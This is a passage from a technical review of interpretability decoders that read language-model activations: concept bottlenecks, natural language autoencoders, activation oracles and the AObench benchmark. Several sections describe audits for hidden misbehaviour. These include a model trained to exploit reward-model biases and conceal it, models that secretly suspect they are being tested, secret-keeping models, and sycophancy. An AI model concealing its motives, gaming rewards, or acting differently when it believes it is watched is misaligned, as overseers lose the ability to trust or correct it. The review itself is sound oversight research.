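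Meng and colleagues had already found in 2024 that neurons related to dates contribute to these errors, and that suppressing those neurons corrects them. Because they changed the target model and its answers changed as a result, this is causal evidence of a kind the refusal case lacks. It shows that the decoder and the concepts had identified a factor that affects the model.

However, most of the confidence comes from the earlier experiment. The researchers knew which explanation to look for, and by asking about non-numerical concepts they excluded many other answers. Some date concept will also often be active by chance in a long list. If 1% of all concepts concerned dates and a 20-token question activated 320 concepts at random, the chance of at least one date concept would be

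1 − 0.99³²⁰ ≈ 96%.

Real concepts aren't random, and the researchers looked only at the most active ones, so the true figure could be far lower. But without the rate for other numerical questions, 90% is hard to interpret. It would also help to know whether date concepts are less active when Llama compares two decimals correctly, because if they aren't, their presence wouldn't predict an error.

The case does show a sensible way to use the system. When an answer is unexpected, an auditor can look for related concepts, use them to decide which part of the target to intervene on, and then check the answer with that intervention.

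### Can a person use the concepts?

Some concept descriptions are too poor to help much. One of the closest concepts to a vector representing the Fibonacci sequence had a description about blank tokens in array-like structures. For a vector representing dogs, one of the closest had a description about a bracket followed by the letter "s". In a SynthSys example with a male user, the researchers list concepts for the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as relevant. A decoder can learn that these names indicate a man, but a person reading the list might conclude that the user's name is Jeff.

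A good score doesn't fully solve this problem, because the automated test scores each description as a whole. In the refusal case, the mention of full stops might predict nearly all of the concept's activity while the mention of legal contexts adds nothing. An auditor who relied on the legal part would then have no support for it. The pipeline also writes descriptions from the web passages that activate a concept most strongly, and the concept may mean something else when it is weakly active in a chat.

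These problems arise partly because training fits the concepts to the decoder, which is only a rough stand-in for a person. Huang and colleagues defend linear directions as a compressed summary that people can inspect and the decoder can elaborate on, without claiming that they are the true structure of a model's representations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests adding a reward for how well people do with the assistant's help, using another language model in place of people during training.

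Builders can't currently avoid the problem by switching to the SAE's more readable dictionary, because the SAE worked poorly as an encoder. An auditor could compare an SAE's features with LatentQA's answers, but LatentQA doesn't use those features to produce its answers, so they wouldn't show what an answer was based on.

Huang and colleagues don't test whether the concept lists help people catch the decoder's mistakes. An experiment could show people right and wrong answers, some with the lists and some without, and measure how well they distinguish right from wrong. An Anthropic study of auditing agents suggests that the lists might not help. Tools that surfaced accurate evidence when used on their own often failed to improve an agent's results, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. That study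 tested AI agents with other tools, but a person given hundreds of loosely worded descriptions could have the same difficulties.

Users can also check a decoder's reliability without a bottleneck by asking the same question repeatedly. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues found that an activation oracle named the right word in 46.6% of its unfiltered answers. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. By these figures, the filter discards about 60% of the correct answers.

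Filtering answers by whether samples agree wouldn't catch a stereotype that the decoder repeats every time. It could also discard a useful lead, as it might have done with the dates, which the decoder mentioned in only about 30% of its answers. But Bauer and colleagues measured how much more reliable the remaining answers were, and no comparable figure exists for checking answers against a list of concepts.

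## What changes when the bottleneck is a written description instead of a list of concepts?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of concepts with a few short paragraphs of English. Training needs no labels for what an activation contains, because a description's score depends only on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

### From an activation to text and back

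The verbaliser is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The program replaces one token's embedding with an activation scaled to a fixed length, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives the description inside a second fixed prompt, and a trained affine map converts its last-token vector into the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the map is needed because this vector comes from a model reading a description, whereas the original activation came from a model reading the source text.

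If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

They first scale every activation to length 1. If the rebuilt vector also has length 1, then

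‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = 2 − 2 cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The score therefore ignores the activation's magnitude, as norm matching does.

FVE is stricter than cosine similarity. Suppose the mean of the normalised activations has length 0.8. Always guessing the mean's direction would then give an average cosine of 0.8, with no information about any particular activation. The variance, which is the denominator in FVE, would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so an FVE of 0.7 would require an average squared error of 0.108, or a cosine of about 0.95.

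### Why training needs reinforcement learning

The concept encoder can learn from its decoder's errors through gradients, but the reconstructor's gradients can't reach the verbaliser because the verbaliser samples discrete words. A small change in the verbaliser's weights makes the word "rabbit" more or less likely, but can't turn "rabbit" into a slightly different word that would change the reconstruction.

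Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning to get around this, with −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as the basic reward. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If three descriptions give errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

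This reward does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both modules first learned from these summaries, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its initial style. The descriptions are readable because they began as imitations of Claude's guesses, which Claude made without access to the activations.

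### How informative the descriptions become

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the descriptions to a separate model and used five tests to check whether it could recover facts that the activation should contain. Scores generally rose during training, but sometimes only a little. On classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it had most of its ability on that test before reinforcement learning. They concede that a model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

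Bazzani and Mossing (who also worked on the original NLA) looked for questions where the text is not enough in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that gave the answer away. With almost all of 32 wordings, Qwen was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is better evidence against text inversion than most decoders have. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations for such questions.

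Further training can also make descriptions less useful. In 12 runs of 500 steps, every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for the historical period and for naming the method behind a maths answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the reconstructor may crowd out those an auditor wants.

Copying the source text helps reconstruction a great deal. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions contained verbatim quotations averaging 11 tokens, compared with about 3 for the standard NLA. Descriptions are too short to reproduce a long context in full, but a verbaliser could get much of its reward by quoting the end of the context.

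### What the audits found

In the most demanding test, an agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found this motive in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

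The NLA started from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained information about the biases. Building a decoder from a Taboo model whose weights contain the secret word creates the same problem. However, NLAs that read a later layer didn't mention reward models, although they often named particular biases. If they started from the same weights, the activations must also have made a difference. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which probably helped the agents with NLAs. The NLA gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the biases.

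Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed this suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness shifted the rate in the expected direction.

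Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing a prompt's artificial format would respond to these changes in the same way. The experiments therefore support using NLAs to compare how artificial different tests seem to a model, but are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. In a separate study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, which Bazzani and Mossing cite, NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

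### Does a good reconstruction show that the description is true?

Many descriptions contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text states a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveys that the text is about someone's real name but offers three wrong names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that descriptions are more reliable on general themes than on details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

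They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The judge compared claims only with the text before the activation, so a correct claim about what the model was planning to write next could count as unsupported. These figures may therefore be too high, although the invented names would still be errors.

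There is only weak evidence that false claims can be caught by checking whether they harm the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing a true one worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA by comparing rebuilt activations with the original. In all 320 comparisons, the verbaliser's description gave a better reconstruction than a description of an activation from another conversation. It did better than copies of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so a sample of 35 barely distinguishes this from the 50% expected by chance. The unedited descriptions probably contained false claims too, which muddies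 the comparison. Still, reconstruction quality was far more reliable for matching a description to its activation than for detecting an added false claim.

The strongest evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description comes from Zhang and Turner's *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (2026). They replaced Claude's summaries with implausible statements before training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting NLA reconstructed nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This can happen because the verbaliser and reconstructor learn together. If the verbaliser always describes legal documents as stories about cats, the reconstructor can learn that cats stand for law.

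Tests for a private code between the modules would miss a code based on false meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, rewording a description had a similarly small effect. These results make it unlikely that a code depends on particular words or their order. But rewording a false description such as "a story about cats" as "a tale about felines" preserves its false meaning, so the reconstructor could still decode it.

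Lek and colleagues changed the reward to reduce confabulation. With normalised vectors, the best reconstruction depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and a description correctly limits the options to left and right. The average is zero with or without the description, so the description gets no reward for this information. Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, so most claims still lacked support. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness.

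Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. When they did it only for 50 extra steps at the end, the claims became substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer. However, a judge can check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

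### Text and concepts compared

| | Concept bottleneck | Text bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone, once the concepts have labels, though some labels are poor | Anyone, though the writing gets worse during training |
| Can a user check it against the activation? | The scores follow directly from the activation, but the labels need a separate test | Reconstruction tests the description as a whole, but hardly tests single claims |
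| Can it answer any question? | Yes, through the decoder | Not directly; another model can try to answer from the description |
| Cost per activation | One pass through a small encoder | About 500 generated tokens |

A written description can express relations that a list of concepts loses, such as which of two people distrusts the other. But a concept keeps the same direction and label across activations, while the verbaliser generates new text for each one and could use the same phrase for different things.

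The reconstructor also allows a test that the concept decoder doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and edited it to suggest "mouse". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the rescaled difference between the two to Opus's own activation. Opus then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model used, and it doesn't depend on the reconstruction score.

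Written descriptions take far more computation than lists of concepts. An eight-billion-parameter model needs roughly 4 trillion multiplications for 500 tokens, about 30,000 times as many as the concept encoder needs to score its whole dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 H100-hours, while the activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 H200-hours.

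Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, this helped reveal fabricated answers, which left traces across many tokens, but made Taboo words harder to recover because their traces were concentrated at one position. Auditors may also be able to reuse an NLA on fine-tuned versions of its target. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. When they described the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original, they recovered the secret word for most of the models.

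### Turning the verbaliser into a question-answering decoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers for Opus 4.6 from four points in training and fine-tuned them on the LatentQA data to answer questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus fine-tuned on the same questions without earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the verbaliser from before reinforcement learning sometimes did best.

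Preparing the model with the text-prediction task from activation oracles, limited to earlier text, often worked just as well and took less compute. But after two or three million examples, the resulting decoders ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the text instead. Simple changes to the wording of a question shifted scores for all the decoders, by up to ten percentage points.

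Bauer and colleagues still expect NLAs to become the better starting point for activation oracles. Predicting nearby text teaches a decoder to recover words, while an NLA learns to describe activations in sentences without human labels. They also attribute part of the weak result to the LatentQA questions and suggest making new ones from topics that recur across many descriptions of the same activation.

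That would probably remove many of the claims that the verbaliser invents at random, since repeated claims are more often true. It would not remove errors that the verbaliser makes consistently, like those that Zhang and Turner produced by changing the initial summaries. A decoder trained on such questions would learn these errors as correct answers.

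## How much do these choices matter, and how well have they been measured?

Most experiments so far have changed one part of a decoder and tested it on tasks picked for that part, so their gains are hard to compare. In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues tried changes to the data and the architecture on the same benchmark with the same training budget. Better questions helped most, but all the gains were small, and scoring the same oracle differently can change its result by more than any of these gains.

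### What AObench measures

AObench contains eleven evaluations, which Bauer and colleagues ran on oracles for Qwen3-8B.

| Evaluation | What the decoder has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Answer differently for the same tokens when the text before them was different |
| Hallucination | Describe the target's reasoning without inventing details |
| Missing information | Notice that the target lacks a fact it needs |
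| Sycophancy | Detect that the target adjusted its answer to the user's opinion |
| Taboo | Name the secret word |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the target's system prompt |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the target's choice on a multiple-choice question if it had to stop reasoning and answer |
| Number prediction | Give the numbers in an equation from activations on that equation |
| Vagueness | Describe the target's reasoning in specific terms that could turn out wrong |
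| Domain confusion | Identify what kind of problem the target is working on |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning |

The PersonaQA evaluation here is about system prompts, not invented biographies as its name suggests. The suite is meant to resist text inversion, but a decoder could pass at least the number prediction and domain confusion evaluations by recovering the text. A higher average score may therefore come partly from better text recovery.

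The same team designed both the benchmark and the new recipe. The recipe's new training questions are about the target's written reasoning, as are many of the evaluations, so the benchmark may favour the new questions. However, scores rose on most of the eleven evaluations, and no single evaluation accounted for the result.

### From 0.244 to 0.435

The original activation oracle recipe scored 0.244, and the full new recipe scored 0.435. Every run used 50 million training tokens and matched learning rates. The table lists the changes that Bauer and colleagues tested one at a time.

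| Change | Gain on AObench | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about the target's reasoning instead of LatentQA's | 0.066 (to 0.310) | Three seeds |
| Text prediction on the target's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.030 (to 0.274) | Three seeds |
| Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 | Three seeds |
| Reading layers 21 to 25 together | 0.05, over either layer 22 or layer 18 | Three seeds |
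| Doubling the injection strength | Marginal | Number not stated |
| All changes together | 0.191 (to 0.435) | Several seeds where compute allowed |

They also added the changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The new questions were added first and made the largest difference. The doubled strength was added last and made a small difference.

The gains from the individual changes can't simply be added to explain the total, because the changes aren't all independent. The new questions and the new text-prediction data both use the target's written reasoning, an overlap that Bauer and colleagues acknowledge. This overlap should make the joint gain smaller than the sum of the individual gains, yet the joint gain is larger. The gains from the two data changes and from using layers 21 to 25 add up to 0.146, or 0.171 if the gain from the five layers is relative to layer 22. That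 leaves 0.020 to 0.045 for the doubled strength and for any way the changes reinforce one another. The layer comparison also has a different starting point, since the original recipe mixes three depths.

A full comparison would train every combination of the four changes. Each change is on or off, so there are 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three seeds each. At the speed Karvonen and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B, these runs would take roughly 370 H100-hours, plus somewhat more for the longer multi-layer prompts.

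Shorter runs might be enough, because Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement after 10% of training. (They put this at about 200,000 tokens, although 10% of their budget is five million.)

Three seeds per recipe are few for differences this small. A gain of 0.025 is significant at the 95% level only if the standard deviation among runs of the same recipe is about 0.011 or less. More seeds would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from using one target model and a limited set of test questions.

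The evidence that data matters more than architecture is moderate. Replacing the questions gained 0.066, while the layer changes together gained 0.050 or 0.075, depending on how one reads the ambiguous caption. If the 50 million tokens include placeholders, the five-layer oracle answered fewer questions during training, so its gain may be underestimated.

The ranking also depends on what a builder wants to improve. Doubling the strength hardly changed the overall score but noticeably raised the hallucination score. Over the ladder, the hallucination score rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, after an initial setback that Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions. An oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to produce a detectable fabrication. Most of the improvement in vagueness came from the new questions and the additional layers.

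### When "No" is the answer to everything

Because of its habit of answering "No", the original oracle got only 50% of the answers right on AObench's sycophancy test, but its ROC AUC was 0.83. This measure, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC = *p*(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ · *p*(*s*₊ = *s*₋).

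Here *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the scores of a sycophantic and an honest response. Each score is the decoder's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No", where a logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The metric is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

Suppose two sycophantic responses score −1 and −2, and two honest ones score −3 and −4. Every score is below zero, so the decoder answers "No" all four times and is right half the time. But both sycophantic responses score higher than both honest ones, so the AUC is 1. The decoder can distinguish the two kinds of response, but its threshold of zero is too high.

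Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions, partly because it depends less on how the question is worded. AUC is also the better measure for comparing designs, since a change that only reduces a decoder's bias toward answering "No" would raise accuracy but not AUC. However, AUC can overstate how useful a decoder is in practice, because an auditor with one transcript and no labelled examples doesn't know where to set the threshold and still receives the answer "No".

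Choosing the question carefully can remove some of this bias. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The researchers gave an activation oracle the two options in both orders and averaged the difference between their logits, which largely cancels out a preference for the last option mentioned.

### What a text reader or a probe can do

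AUC measures how well a decoder separates the cases, but not whether it needed the activations to do so. In Bauer and colleagues' one inconclusive trial, the text-only model did about as well as the decoder. This control is hard to beat because the decoder and the target start from the same weights, so a copy that reads the whole text can compute much the same activations itself.

Bauer and colleagues report no text-only score for AObench as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.244 to 0.435 a text-only model would also have gained from training on the new questions.

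Linear probes are an alternative that needs less compute when labelled examples exist. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a set of difficult tasks about models' written reasoning, one narrow task at a time. The oracles consistently matched probes but never clearly beat them. LatentQA's 32-point lead over probes doesn't contradict this, because it came from factual questions that an ordinary model answered equally well from the text.

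A user with a fixed question and enough labels can train a linear probe, which is a single direction, and has little reason to train a decoder with billions of parameters. The reason to train a decoder is to answer questions that nobody anticipated and that have no labels, but its answers to those questions are also the hardest to score.

Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model. Bauer and colleagues found that a judge had trouble telling good oracle answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. They also tried training on judges' verdicts. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers often led to mode collapse, in which a model produces much the same output whatever the input, while reinforcement learning raised some scores and lowered others. Small differences in judged scores, such as those for vagueness, therefore need caution, and Bauer and colleagues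 recommend also reading the answers by hand.

### The usability criticisms

Much of AObench responds to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, in which Jakkli and colleagues tried the original oracles on Qwen3-32B, mostly while it was reasoning. A judge classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. For example, the oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of the model on almost any maths problem. Other answers were specific but wrong, such as one that described the model as counting the eggs laid by two hens when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

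Three of their tests were ones where text inversion doesn't help.

- For number prediction, the target received an arithmetic problem and had to answer without written reasoning. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.
- For missing information, the oracle received activations from identical words after either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.
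- For sycophancy, its AUC was about 0.55, or 0.60 with activations from the whole response.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result largely to the oracle's habit of answering "No". This explanation is incomplete because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC, and a uniform bias toward "No" doesn't lower an AUC computed from logits. The explanation would work if they computed the AUC from the plain answers instead. The AUC would then be the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, and an oracle that always answers "No" would get exactly 0.5.

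Chance could also account for much of the difference. The dataset had ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt contributed one response, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 would be

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 · 10 · 10)) ≈ 0.13,

so 0.60 and 0.83 are less than two standard errors apart. The target models differed as well. Jakkli and colleagues got an AUC of 0.77 from a probe, but they scored it on its own training data, so it isn't a reliable benchmark for the oracle.

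Their favourable results have similar limits. When the oracle had to choose among four reasons for backtracking, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that received only the words at the same positions. The test had 15 questions, so the oracle got about three more right. The oracle also detected a weak pirate steering vector before the target's text showed any change. This may help explain the good results on secret-keeping models, because narrow fine-tuning can act much like adding a fixed vector.

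In another test, the researchers introduced a different mistake into the target's earlier reasoning but left the words at the supplied positions unchanged. The oracle adjusted its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all 8, it restated a word that appeared just before the supplied positions.

The new recipe reduced some of these problems. On AObench, the specificity of answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain but still a low score. Activation sensitivity also improved, which is relevant because that test is the closest to the missing-information and edited-reasoning experiments. In the conference version of their paper, Bauer and colleagues call their gains on hallucination and vagueness "modest but significant".

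The two faults are hard to remove together. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the critical post, the oracles hallucinate confidently when pushed to be specific. The new recipe adopts Jakkli and colleagues' proposal to train on the target's reasoning, but not their proposal to train the oracle to admit uncertainty.

### How far can a user trust agreement between samples?

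Until oracles are trained to express uncertainty, users can estimate it by sampling several answers to the same question. Bauer and colleagues' consensus filter keeps a Taboo answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree. Accuracy rose from 46.6% without the filter to 94.3% on the answers it kept. Out of 1,000 questions, a user would receive 194 answers, about 11 of them wrong, and no answer to the rest.

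To use agreement as a probability, a user needs to know that it is calibrated, so that answers with 80% agreement are right about 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on four oracles trained with the original recipe. They used Taboo with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle, which makes 6,000 cases per oracle. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed

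ECE = Σ (*n*_g / *N*) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where *n*_g is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total. A group with 80% average confidence and 60% accuracy contributes a gap of 20 points, weighted by its size.

The table gives the results. Free answers are the oracle's most likely text. The forced choice is whichever of the 20 candidate words the oracle assigned the highest probability. Agreement is the share of 20 samples, drawn at temperature 1, that gave the most common answer.

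| Target model | Depths where the word was readable | Free answers correct | Forced choices correct | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25–89% | 41% | 65% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58–91% | 23% | 53% | 15 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24–50% | 22% | 59% | 18 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50–95% | 43% | 55% | 13 points |

Agreement is well calibrated on Qwen3-8B, the model Bauer and colleagues worked with, but clearly worse on the other three models, so their threshold of eight in ten may give less than 94% accuracy on those. A higher sampling temperature makes the answers more varied and corrects some of the calibration error, and Torrielli and colleagues could choose a good temperature with only five labelled secret words. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such labels, but can still use agreement to decide which answers to check first.

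Asking the oracle to state its confidence doesn't work. On Gemma-2-9B it wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. The probabilities it assigned to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", did contain a useful signal, although the most likely label was nearly always "very high". The probabilities also differed when the oracle gave its default answer of "No".

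The forced-choice results have a similar cause. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word when forced to choose, so it had extracted some information that its free answer left out. A new design could therefore raise the Taboo score just by discouraging generic answers. Reporting both scores would reveal this, although the forced choice is an easier task and requires the list of candidates.

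### Results that rest on one model

The depths in the table come from a sweep over every layer of the four target models, with 100 cases per layer. Halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, where a builder might start, the oracle named only 6% of the words, compared with 5% for guessing from the list. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy declined in the second half of the model, so Bauer and colleagues' advice to read at about 65% depth would have been wrong there. That decline probably explains why Karvonen and colleagues got better results at 50% depth than at 75% when they ran Taboo on Gemma-2-9B. The best layer for Qwen3-8B, however, was above the midpoint.

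Retraining for the exact layer seems less important. On each model, the best of the three trained depths came within three to five points of the best layer overall, and with 100 cases per layer the standard error is up to five points.

The read layer looked settled until researchers tried more models. The choices below have had no such test, at least on the measure given.

| Choice | Only model tested | Measure |
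|---|---|---|
| New questions, and text prediction on the target's reasoning | Qwen3-8B | AObench |
| Strength of norm-matched injection | Qwen3-8B | AObench |
| Fixed-scale replacement against norm-matched addition | Qwen3-8B | Informal comparison of runs |
| Number of positions for questions about reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Judged explanations of backtracking |
| Write layer 0 against layer 1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Secret-keeping tasks |
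| Write layers 7 and later | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Test loss |
| LoRA against full fine-tuning, other things equal | Llama-3.1-8B | Descriptions of SAE features |
| Concept bottleneck against raw activations | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Four question-answering tests |

Reading several layers together has had tests on two models, but both belong to the Qwen3 family.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a later experiment, also on Qwen3-8B alone, that supports the view that training data matters. The experiment changed only the model that supplied the activations and kept the training procedure and questions fixed. Oracles trained on activations from a Taboo model failed to detect that model's secret word. An auditor would do better to train the oracle on activations from the original model.

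Newer recipes often change too many things at once to show which ones help. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target, each written into the matching layer of the decoder. This avoids any mismatch between read and write layers, and presumably needs only one placeholder per token. But the oracle also uses a rank-16 adapter, and it was trained with a learning rate ten times that of the original recipe and a different data mixture. Its results can't be credited to the matched layers without runs that vary each of these choices separately.

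### Reproducing the results

Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) tried to use LatentQA as a baseline for *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* in September 2026 but couldn't reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint. They left it out, reasoning that a broken baseline would have made their own method look good. They don't describe what went wrong, so this is weak evidence against LatentQA's published results. Several other teams have trained their own LatentQA decoders, which suggests that the method works even if the released files no longer do.

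Descriptions of a recipe can also be unreliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* credits its training recipe to Karvonen and colleagues, but it lists layer 18 as the decoder's write layer, where the original uses layer 1, and its formula omits the original's norm matching. Either the experiment departed from the recipe in both respects, or the description is wrong.

Even the same recipe can produce different activations with different software. On Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues found that one fast implementation of attention lowered the saved activations' cosine similarity with a reference version to between 0.87 and 0.97. The generated text was identical, so it would not have revealed the problem. They found it by comparing the activations directly, which takes one extra run of the target model.
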